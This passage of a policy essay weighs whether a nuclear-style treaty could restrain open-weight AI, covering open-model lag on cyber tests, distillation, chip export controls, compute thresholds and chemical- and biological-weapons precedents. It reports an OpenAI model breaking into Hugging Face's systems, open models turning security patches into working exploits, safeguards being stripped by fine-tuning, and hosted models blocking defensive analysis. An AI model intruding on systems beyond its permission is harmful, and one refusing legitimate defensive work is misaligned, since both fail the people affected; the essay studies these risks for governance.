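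AISI also used simulated networks to test whether a model could carry out a long attack by itself. One exercise had 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than its results on short tasks because it had fewer networks to test on, and they lacked the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

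The lag looked longer again by the autumn. In October, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months on its cyber index, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model. One explanation is that closed models had made an unusually large jump in April, and AISI had warned that open models might not repeat it on the usual schedule. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together and found it significantly weaker than the newest closed models with strong cyber skills (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

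All these estimates depend on the tests. Developers can tune models to well-known public benchmarks, and *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the real gap is almost twice what these benchmarks show. If the same correction applied to Epoch AI's general figure of four months, the gap would be nearly eight. But testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals and so exaggerate the gap. Comparisons of public models also miss any stronger closed models that companies have not released.

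A lag gives defenders time to prepare, but it does not make the trailing models harmless. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which was half a year behind the leaders, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 for each of six versions. For a treaty, when published weights pass a fixed level of danger matters more than how far they trail a moving frontier.

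### What distillation adds

Some of a model's abilities can spread even if its weights stay secret. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains another model to produce similar answers. The second model acquires some of the first one's skill without its developer seeing the first one's weights. In January 2025, DeepSeek published its R1 model along with six much smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1.

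A company that sells access to a closed model can forbid distillation in its terms, look for suspicious patterns of questions and close the accounts responsible. It can also keep its strongest model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. None of these measures works once a model's weights are published, because anyone distilling it can run it privately. R1's licence expressly allowed distillation. Each strong open-weight release therefore gives other developers a model they can use to train their own, as well as one they can use directly.

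A developer that distils another model still needs a capable model of its own to train and the chips to train it, and training on the other model's answers does not transfer all of its abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that reliance on distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did poorly at exploiting software flaws compared with its general ability. This explanation is plausible, but the test results alone cannot confirm it. If it is correct, the hardest and most dangerous skills may spread more slowly than general benchmarks imply.

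Distillation can also happen with the developer's permission. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes that leading American companies sell distillation rights to American makers of open-weight models, so that users have an alternative to Chinese ones. Negotiators of a treaty to stop the spread of capability would have to decide whether such sales count as proliferation, even though they transfer no weights.

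### Whether governments can act before release

AI Frontiers objects that AI has no input as controllable as plutonium. This objection relies on the concept of an excludable good, which is one whose owner can keep other people from using it. AI Frontiers also notes that companies often profit by making their trained models widely available, which makes the spread of models even harder to prevent. It considers chips the closest counterpart to enriched uranium, though a poor one.

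It also argues that if open models a few months behind the leaders are good enough for most business, criminal and routine military purposes, controls on the few companies at the frontier would miss most of the uses that matter. The evidence since 2025 supports this argument, at least for models already published. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries.

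The argument is weaker for unpublished models. Only a few well-funded companies are in a position to decide whether to publish the largest ones. AI Central counted six major developers of competitive open-weight models, in three countries. Governments know who they are and can inspect, license or forbid a release while the weights are still on the company's servers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points.

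In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" language models. Alibaba has since released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber skills of new models before release. One analyst told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards these capabilities as strategic assets. A state that sees them this way may restrict exports without accepting any limit on those it keeps.

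DeepSeek went further in December with a policy under which it might withhold the weights of its strongest models. According to Inc. Russia, the policy has three levels, which the company assigns separately for cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control over autonomous systems. A model weaker than the best open-weight models in an area needs only standard checks before release. One that matches or beats them but trails the best closed models needs a further risk assessment and approval from an internal ethics committee. If a model equals the best closed models in any area, DeepSeek must show a sufficient margin of safety before it publishes the weights.

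This scheme is flawed because both dividing lines move. Once any company publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek may treat its own next model of the same strength more leniently, even if the ability is just as dangerous as before. A treaty could fix the lines, but only if states could define them in absolute terms.

Low costs also weaken the case for control before release. The computing for gpt-oss-120b cost a few million dollars, which many companies, universities and rich individuals could afford. The best open-weight models of late 2026 probably cost more, so governments can expect a few developers to be able to build models that good and many more to be able to build weaker ones. If the weaker models can also have the dangerous abilities, control before release becomes far harder.

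Even for the most capable models, such control works only if every government with a capable developer takes part. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. The nuclear suppliers faced a similar problem with exporters outside their group, but those exporters could supply only the material and equipment they had, one shipment at a time. A single developer that publishes its weights can supply anyone who wants them at once, with no limit on the number of copies.

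## Whether advanced chips could be controlled as enriched uranium is

Because anyone can copy software, supporters of a nuclear-style treaty reasonably propose controlling chips, which can't be downloaded. A treaty could leave PyTorch, research papers and small models alone, and restrict only who may gather enough advanced chips to train a very capable model. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains why many proposals start from compute. Large training runs use buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, suppliers can refuse to sell the chips, and the amount of calculation is a number that a law can refer to.

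### Who makes the chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train large models, but TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, building up the circuits layer by layer on discs of silicon. TSMC prints the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Inside each machine, a laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, heating the tin until it emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Very smooth mirrors direct this light onto the silicon to print the circuit pattern. The short wavelength lets TSMC draw finer lines and fit more transistors on a chip.

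The processor also needs a constant supply of data, so it sits next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Three companies make nearly all of this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

A country that wanted to make the best chips on its own would have to replace all these companies and many of their suppliers. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that this supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a few friendly governments could control the supply.

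### Chips as a bottleneck

A bottleneck has to be necessary, scarce and controllable. Advanced chips are clearly necessary for the largest models. OpenAI's figures for gpt-oss-120b imply that a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 43 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or roughly 20,000 chips running for three months. But a developer can use a larger number of old chips instead of new ones and pay more for electricity, whereas fissile material in a bomb has no substitute. A less capable model also needs far fewer chips.

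Advanced chips are scarce too. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that they make up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so a treaty could ignore phones, cars and laptops. Belfield adds that states cannot usefully stockpile them, because each new generation soon makes the previous one uncompetitive. That is true for a company competing at the frontier, but an old chip still does as many calculations as it did when new, so a group that only wants to reach a fixed level of dangerous capability can go on using it.

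The comparison with uranium is weakest on control. Chips come in separate units, like the fuel assemblies at a power reactor, so an inspector should be able to account for every one. But a developer can use chips without possessing them. A company in Beijing can rent chips in Malaysia, train a model on them and download the weights. A state that pays a foreign plant to enrich uranium still has to bring the uranium home, past customs officers and inspectors.

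### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield, then at the University of Cambridge, proposed a treaty called the Secure Chips Agreement in a paper he wrote in September 2024 and posted online in July 2025. The agreement would start with the countries that make advanced chips and the equipment to produce them. Other states could join if they regulated their own frontier developers, tracked their advanced chips and followed the safeguards of a new International AI Agency.

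Members could import advanced chips in large quantities, but states outside the agreement and members that the agency found in breach could not. A state could regain access by coming into compliance. Article III of the NPT similarly forbids members to export nuclear material or processing equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states except under IAEA safeguards. The agreement would rely on the agency to decide what counts as safe practice and check for it, and would give states a reason to let the agency in.

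Belfield expects this to take years and divides it into four phases:

1. Producers give each advanced chip an identity number and report every sale to a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin.
2. Each holder becomes responsible for the chips it has received, and auditors make random checks. If a chip goes missing, the last recorded holder has to answer for it.
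3. Members require security features in the chips themselves, such as a means of confirming their location.
4. Members stop supplying large quantities to any state outside the agency.

The random checks in the second phase are more practical than they may sound, because a frontier training run needs thousands of chips and auditors could notice a diversion that large without finding every missing chip.

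Non-nuclear-weapon states renounce the bomb altogether under the NPT, whereas members of the Secure Chips Agreement could still build the most powerful models if they followed the rules. This should make the agreement easier to accept, although Belfield concedes that large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the conditions, and that critics could call the agreement as unequal as the NPT.

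China is a greater difficulty. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, but the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies. The agreement would then not bind the main publishers of weights. It could only slow them by withholding chips, which the United States already tries to do. Belfield replies that his scheme, unlike a simple ban, would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips.

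The agreement also would not stop a member's own companies from publishing weights unless the agency's safeguards prohibited it. Belfield suggests that national regulators could eventually decide whether a high-risk model may be deployed, but a treaty on open-source AI would have to state that publishing the weights counts as deployment.

### What export controls have achieved

The United States has been restricting the supply of chips since 7 October 2022, which gives some evidence of how a treaty might work. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the official history and comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports. The 2022 rule covered advanced chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making them. Its purpose was different from the NPT's. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said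 in a speech quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

Nvidia responded by designing chips for China, including the H800, that exchanged data with other chips slowly enough to stay within the limits. BIS extended the limits to these chips in October 2023, but DeepSeek had already obtained H800s, and it used 2,048 of them to train its V3 model, released in December 2024.

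Smuggling is harder to measure. Belfield wrote in 2024 that it was small and insignificant according to most assessments. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, later estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That many chips, if all were as powerful as an H100, could carry out seven training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at the same time. The range is too wide to say with confidence whether the smuggling was minor or serious, and IAEA inspectors would not tolerate similar uncertainty about plutonium.

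American investigators are still examining Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with data centres in Malaysia. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. The company denies diverting any to China. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 but did not request records from Nvidia until May 2025.

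China also makes its own AI chips, chiefly Huawei's Ascend series. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 of them that year. Output has probably risen since, though Chinese factories still lack ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. The controls give China a strong reason to replace foreign suppliers, and any success would weaken a treaty that relied on those controls.

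The United States then loosened its policy. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the government would refuse to license exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Officials now judge each application on its merits. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American customers' orders, and a laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. China may receive at most one chip for every two of the same model that American customers have received. The buyer must also screen its customers, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Some of these conditions resemble safeguards, but none concerns what kind of AI model the buyer trains or whether it publishes the weights.

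Renting chips remained the largest legal gap. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that companies headquartered in China need a licence to buy advanced chips even for sites outside China (Quartz, 2026), but they could still rent them from other owners. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that this kind of remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

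BIS addressed this gap with a rule released on 16 November 2026. The official notice, *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, gives 19 November as the publication date, and the rule took effect that day. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know the centre will provide companies from China or other restricted countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates the limit to about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

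National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to the combined capacity of data centres that share work, and that it can cover chips already installed if their owner starts serving restricted customers. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts some American companies. Operators that already serve restricted customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. It is too early to know how well this will work, and much depends on how many licences officials grant, since they will again decide case by case.

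Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the same rule abolished the American export control on model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The government had never enforced the Diffusion Rule, which exempted published weights anyway. American controls therefore now apply to hardware but not to model weights, which is the opposite of what a treaty on open-weight models would need.

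The controls have a mixed record. Chinese developers have complained of shortages and gone to considerable trouble to rent chips abroad, so the controls have clearly hindered them. Those developers have still produced models about three months behind the best public American ones on general tests and roughly half a year behind on cyber-attack skills. Nobody can know how well they would have done with unlimited chips. American policy has also changed direction twice in 2026, and a treaty would need suppliers to keep the same rules for much longer.

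### How better methods lower the compute a model needs

Even perfect control of chips would have to deal with algorithmic efficiency, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Suppose that a dangerous capability needs C₀ FLOP today and that better methods divide this amount by a factor g every year. After t years it needs

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

If C₀ is 10²⁶ FLOP, the requirement drops to 10²⁵ when gᵗ = 10, so t = ln 10 / ln g. The table shows t for three values of g, along with the time until the same capability needs only 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b.

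| Yearly factor g | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Time until 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 2.7 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 16 | 10 months | 1.1 years |

At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $86 million in computing, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $8.6 million. So on the slowest of these assumptions, a well-funded start-up or university could afford a capability now confined to large companies in about two years, even if chips became no cheaper.

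The value of g is uncertain. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given performance in language models had halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. Their range of 5 to 14 months puts g between 1.8 and 5.3, so the compute needed would take between 1.4 and 3.9 years to fall tenfold. DeepSeek's V3.2 offers a rough check. It used a fifth of GPT-4's compute less than three years later, which would make g about 1.8 if the two models were equally good. V3.2 is much better, so g must have been higher.

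A g of 6 is therefore slightly above Epoch AI's range, and 16 is far above it. Counting distillation, better data and improvements made after the main training run, which the 2024 estimate mostly left out, makes higher rates more plausible. But that estimate was based on how well models predict text, and the compute needed for dangerous skills may fall at a different rate. Past gains also may not continue.

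For example, this could affect the limit in the November rule. A data centre with 750 H100s, the point where the licence requirement begins, could train gpt-oss-120b in about four months and perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. If g is 3, then in two years' time a year's work on the same chips could produce a model that would take about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today.

Centrifuges made enrichment cheaper without reducing the amount of material a bomb needs, so the IAEA's significant quantity has stayed the same for decades. Negotiators of an AI treaty would have to lower their limit on training compute regularly to keep covering equally dangerous models, and each reduction would bring more companies and universities under the rules. Ansari reports that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed limit would cover more and more ordinary commercial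 models. It would also miss dangerous models that efficient developers had trained with less compute.

Delay in building the controls makes this worse. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, then about four more years to become widespread enough. At g = 3, the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall about 400-fold in five and a half years and more than 6,000-fold in eight. Ansari also warns that chip manufacturing may not stay so concentrated for that long. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if there were large gains in algorithms or in training across separate sites.

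### Training across scattered sites

Developers usually train a model on chips in one place because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Each group of chips calculates corrections to the weights from its own share of the training data, then all the groups combine their corrections before the next step. For a model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, one set of corrections takes up 200 gigabytes, which would take about 27 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection. If the calculation for each step took ten seconds, the chips would spend more than 99% of their time waiting.

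One way around this is DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before exchanging results. With an exchange every 500 steps, the chips in this example would work for 83 minutes and then wait for 27, so they would be idle only about a quarter of the time. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on chips spread over three continents. That run took roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶. It shows that the method works, but the largest models may still lose quality or efficiency when trained this way.

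Spreading training across many sites doesn't reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and may increase it, so a registry of chip sales would work about as well as before. Inspectors looking for one huge building with its own power supply would find it harder to detect the training, because a developer could divide a run that needs 20,000 chips among 27 sites of about 750 each. The November rule addresses this by counting the combined capacity of linked data centres, but officials first have to discover the links. A secret centrifuge plant can also be small, but it needs uranium, whereas a small data centre needs only chips that have many lawful uses.

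### What a delay is worth

Chip controls come too late to stop someone from running a single copy of a model that is already public. Even Kimi K3 needs only about 64 chips, far below the limit in the November rule. Controls could still restrict how many copies one group runs at once, which matters for a large campaign of cyber-attacks.

Supporters can reply that delaying the next and more dangerous model is worthwhile even if nobody can withdraw the last one. The formula for erosion also gives an estimate of the delay. If a developer has a tenth of the compute it needs but learns new methods as soon as everyone else, it must wait for efficiency to improve tenfold, which takes 2.1 years at g = 3. If its compute also doubles every six months, the wait falls to about 11 months at g = 3 and about 7 months at g = 16.

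The measured lags of Chinese open-weight models are mostly somewhat shorter than this. Their developers may have faced less than a tenfold shortage, or distillation may have made up for part of the shortage. Either way, chip controls have probably delayed them by months rather than decades.

Those months are worth little unless people use them to prepare, and how much they help depends on the danger. Software companies can use them to find and fix flaws with the help of stronger closed models, though customers are protected only if they install the updates. Protection against new biological weapons may require vaccines, protective equipment and checks on laboratories that make DNA to order, and these could take years to put in place.

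Slowing Libya's bomb programme was useful even after Pakistan's had succeeded, but once one developer publishes an AI model, everyone else can use it, however much chip controls had delayed their own work. The controls would therefore have to slow the fastest developer willing to publish, and slowing the others would make little difference.

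## What the treaty would forbid

To slow the fastest developer willing to publish, a treaty would have to state what that developer may not do, in words an inspector or a court could apply. The NPT's negotiators found this fairly easy. They never defined a nuclear weapon, because few people would mistake one for anything else. Some engineers in the 1960s hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, so Article II also forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to acquire "other nuclear explosive devices", whatever their purpose. Article V promised those states the benefits of any peaceful explosions by the nuclear powers. Very little came of these civilian uses, so industry lost almost nothing from the ban.

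The steps toward a bomb are less distinct. Klyman and Piliero write that enriching uranium to bomb grade has no peaceful purpose, which is slightly too strong, since some research reactors have used such fuel. Still, a laboratory can measure a sample's enrichment, and the percentage means the same thing in every country and decade.

AI has no clear line between peaceful and harmful uses. Klyman and Piliero point out that the system that helps scientists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and that it has no separate "mode" for each use. Hacking skills are also useful to both attackers and defenders. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* reports that after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face analysed the attack with a Chinese open-weight model because hosted models had blocked the work. Ability also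 rises by degrees. A model that solves 40% of a set of hacking problems is more useful to a criminal than one that solves 30%, but a model doesn't become a weapon at any particular score between the two.

### Four possible prohibitions

A ban on dangerous open-source AI could mean any of four rules, which differ in whom they bind and what they leave alone.

A training limit would forbid training a model with more than a set amount of compute, even if the developer planned to keep the weights secret. Anyone could still train smaller models and publish the results, and companies could keep using the large models they already had. The limit would apply equally to closed and open developers, so it would burden the leading American and Chinese companies the most.

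Under a compute limit on publishing, a company could train a model of any size and sell access to it, but would have to keep the weights private if training used more than a set amount of compute. Open-weight models trained with less compute would remain lawful.

A capability limit on publishing would forbid releasing the weights of any model, whatever its size, that agreed tests show to be too skilled at, for example, cyber-attacks or helping someone make a pathogen. Tests of this kind can also be used to encourage openness. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes protecting American companies from antitrust law if they commit to publishing capable models on a regular schedule, once each model has passed an independent evaluation.

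A notice rule would require a developer to test a model and tell an authority about it, perhaps 60 days before publishing. The developer could then publish whatever the results. This would at least give software companies time to repair flaws that the model could find. Klyman and Piliero suggest a similar duty for large training runs, borrowed from the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which each navy warns the other of dangerous manoeuvres.

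A rule requiring notice before a model is released would need to set a minimum model size. Otherwise, students would have to file a report before uploading a class project. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Even among the ten most downloaded, some were about 400 times larger than others.

All four rules would still allow PyTorch and similar libraries, research papers, courses and ordinary datasets. A hospital or a car maker could still use models that are already public. The treaty should say this explicitly, because export-control lists often cover software "specially designed" to develop or produce a listed item. If negotiators copied that phrase, the ban might cover a public program for spreading a training run over thousands of chips.

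### Compute or capability as the measure

Compute has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before starting. For a language model, the usual approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights in use at any moment, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. For each token, the program performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four more to work out the corrections.

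Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10²⁵. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow the first model and forbid the second, though users would probably notice no difference between them.

The limit would also miss capable models trained with better methods, and it would miss more of them each year as the compute needed for training falls. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would forbid publishing GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but allow publishing DeepSeek's much stronger V3.2.

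Capability tests come closer to measuring the danger itself, but testers can run them only after somebody has trained the model, and the results are uncertain. Suppose that a treaty forbade publishing any model able to solve half of all hacking problems of a certain kind, and that inspectors tested each model once on 70 of them, the number of short tasks AISI used. If a model's true success rate is 50%, the standard error of its score is

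√(0.5 × 0.5 / 70) ≈ 0.06

so about 95% of such tests would give a score between 38% and 62%. Using 280 problems would halve the range. Negotiators would still have to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt. If a developer must show that its model is safe, some harmless models will stay private. If inspectors must show that it is dangerous, some dangerous ones will get out.

General benchmarks can't replace tests of particular dangers. Özcan and colleagues compare Anthropic's Opus 4, a closed model that the company thought might help people make chemical or biological weapons, with DeepSeek's R1. An updated R1 with public weights scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index in July 2025. They reasonably treat this as evidence of inconsistent standards, but acknowledge that the index did not measure the risks that worried Anthropic.

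One compromise is to use compute to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which models a developer may publish. This would spare most small developers the expense of testing, but it would miss a small model with an unusual and dangerous skill.

American legislators have proposed other criteria for deciding what to regulate. Representative Nate Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would select models by their capabilities, which the blogger thezvi calls "tricky but in theory great" in *The Once And Future Fable #5*. The FRONTIER Act, as thezvi describes it in *AI #179 Part 2*, would apply its full licensing scheme only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending. Those figures are easy to check, but a research group with no revenue can also publish a dangerous model.

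### The Centre for Future Generations' tiered release

The most detailed version of a capability limit comes from Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. They reject a general choice between open and closed AI, and would match the degree of access to the evidence that a model is safe:

1. Most models remain open for anyone to download.
2. If a frontier model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only verified researchers may download it. The proposal compares this with dbGaP and UK Biobank, which give approved researchers access to genetic and health data.
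3. Other researchers can work with a model in a sandbox, a closed environment where they run experiments without receiving the weights.
4. If no form of release is safe, the developer does not release the model at all.

Government AI safety institutes would set the thresholds and test methods. Özcan and colleagues recommend the UK institute's "safety case", in which a developer makes precise claims about a model's safety and supports them with evidence and argument. They would like formal international standards eventually, but expect these to take too long, so the institutes would first coordinate through their existing network. The treaty would not require anyone to withdraw models that are already public.

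Specialists in each danger would help to write the tests, but their findings can support different policies. In a 2025 report, the US National Academies found that specialised tools for designing proteins and other biological material could not create a pandemic pathogen on their own. The RAND Corporation tested general language models and warned in a report the same year that they were quickly approaching expert performance in biology. Both reports found that a user still needed considerable expertise, but the National Academies' report supports continued monitoring, while RAND's supports earlier restrictions. Negotiators would need a way to settle such differences before agreeing on a pass mark.

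The proposal sets no pass marks of its own. Its second level is vulnerable to leaks, as the leak of Meta's first Llama model showed. A sandbox is safer because the model file stays with the developer, but for most users it would be very like a closed model. Özcan and colleagues also want better technical safeguards, such as weights that resist tampering, encryption that permits only authorised changes, and "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. They accept that all of these are at an early stage.

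The highest level could soon cover many models. Anthropic has said it supports open-weight models without dangerous capabilities, but *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, summer 2026) reports that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year. If so, a strict capability limit, which its supporters present as a middle way, would become a ban on publishing the best models.

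### Five hard cases

The table applies the four rules to awkward cases. It assumes that the stolen model exceeds the compute limit and the others do not.

| Case | Training limit | Compute limit on publishing | Capability limit on publishing | Notice rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model distilled from a large one | Allows it | Allows it | Forbids release if it fails the tests | Applies only if the rule covers small models |
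| A harmless release that fine-tuning makes dangerous | Allows it | Allows it | Forbids release of the altered version | Applies to the altered version if it is large enough |
| A model just under the compute limit | Allows it | Allows it | Depends on the tests | Applies if notice starts at a lower level |
| Stolen weights posted by a third party | Forbids making the model | Forbids the posting | Forbids the posting if the model fails | Forbids posting without notice |
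| A model that later tools make dangerous | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it unless the tests left a margin | Allows it after notice |

Negotiators could try to catch distilled models, which are trained on the answers of larger ones, by adding the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's. A tiny, harmless model distilled from a huge one would then count as huge. Negotiators would also have to agree on what distillation is. The Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* reports that nearly 150 companies called it ordinary craft, not theft, in a 2026 letter. OpenAI signed the letter, although it had accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in breach of its terms.

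Users can fine-tune an open model after it has been tested, so it is uncertain what the test proves. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) discusses the objection that testing open models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, and that this is no reason to omit safeguards. That is a good defence of safeguards, but it does not show that a model that passed with its safeguards on is safe to publish.

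Testers can instead try to make the model dangerous before its release. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b by fine-tuning a copy for biology and hacking, and concluded that even the altered model stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high risk. That result holds only for attackers whose methods are no better than the testers' were. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) says researchers have found that people with limited compute and varying expertise could adapt open models for harmful uses.

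It is also unclear who is responsible for a model once other people alter it. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to one that an American start-up had improved, or to a derivative later hosted in Europe. A capability limit could treat each altered version as a new publication. But none of the four rules would cover a criminal who fine-tunes a public model and keeps the result private.

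The easiest loophole to narrow is training a model with slightly less compute than the amount that triggers a ban. Negotiators could require developers to notify inspectors of any training run that uses at least a tenth of that amount. Developers could still keep training runs just below the ban threshold, but inspectors would know about those models.

If the treaty forbids only publishing model weights, a developer that protects its weights badly breaks no rule when a thief posts them. A careless government could also let a leak happen and deny responsibility. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which is separate from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, requires its members to protect nuclear material and make stealing it a crime. An AI treaty would need similar security duties, and its definition of publishing would have to include reposting a stolen file.

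A model can also become more dangerous after lawful publication, because other people write programs that let it use a computer, correct its own mistakes and keep working for days. Testers could leave a margin for such improvements, but nobody knows how large it should be. A later rule could stop websites from hosting the model, but it would not remove the copies people already had.

### How other treaties draw the line

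The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, had to ban weapons made from substances that industry also uses. It treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless somebody holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. It therefore allows chlorine for cleaning water but prohibits its use in bombs.

Three lists, called schedules, add more precise duties. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few peaceful uses, such as the nerve agent sarin, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene. Plants that produce more than 30 tonnes of one of these a year must declare it, and those that produce more than 200 tonnes can be inspected.

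Combining a general ban with lists of specific chemicals is useful when a new danger appears. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took until November 2019 to agree to add such agents to Schedule 1, but the general ban already covered them. Özcan and colleagues recommend the convention's Scientific Advisory Board, which studies new developments in chemistry, as a model for AI.

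An AI treaty could follow the Chemical Weapons Convention by combining a list of dangerous capabilities with a general ban on releasing models that help with mass harm. But dangerous capabilities would be harder to identify than chemicals, because a chemist can detect sarin in a sample, while the result of an AI test depends on the testers' skill. Members can also destroy stocks of a chemical after adding it to the convention's schedules, but they cannot destroy every copy of a model's published weights.

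The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans agents by purpose instead of listing them. Members may not develop or keep biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The ban therefore covers new organisms without an amendment and allows vaccine research.

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that keep the convention's official texts, yet it secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. Much of this work was done by Biopreparat, an organisation with tens of thousands of employees that officially made medicines and vaccines. The same fermenters and laboratories could be used for medicines or weapons, and the convention had no agency to inspect them. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and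 President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

The Atlantic Council's slogan for AI, "regulate conduct, not code", follows similar logic. A ban on harmful use would apply to a criminal who fine-tunes an open-weight model in private, but every such model would remain lawful. Because everyone would still have access to the capability, the ban is more an alternative to non-proliferation than a form of it. Klyman and Piliero favour limits on behaviour because they think governments cannot contain the technology.

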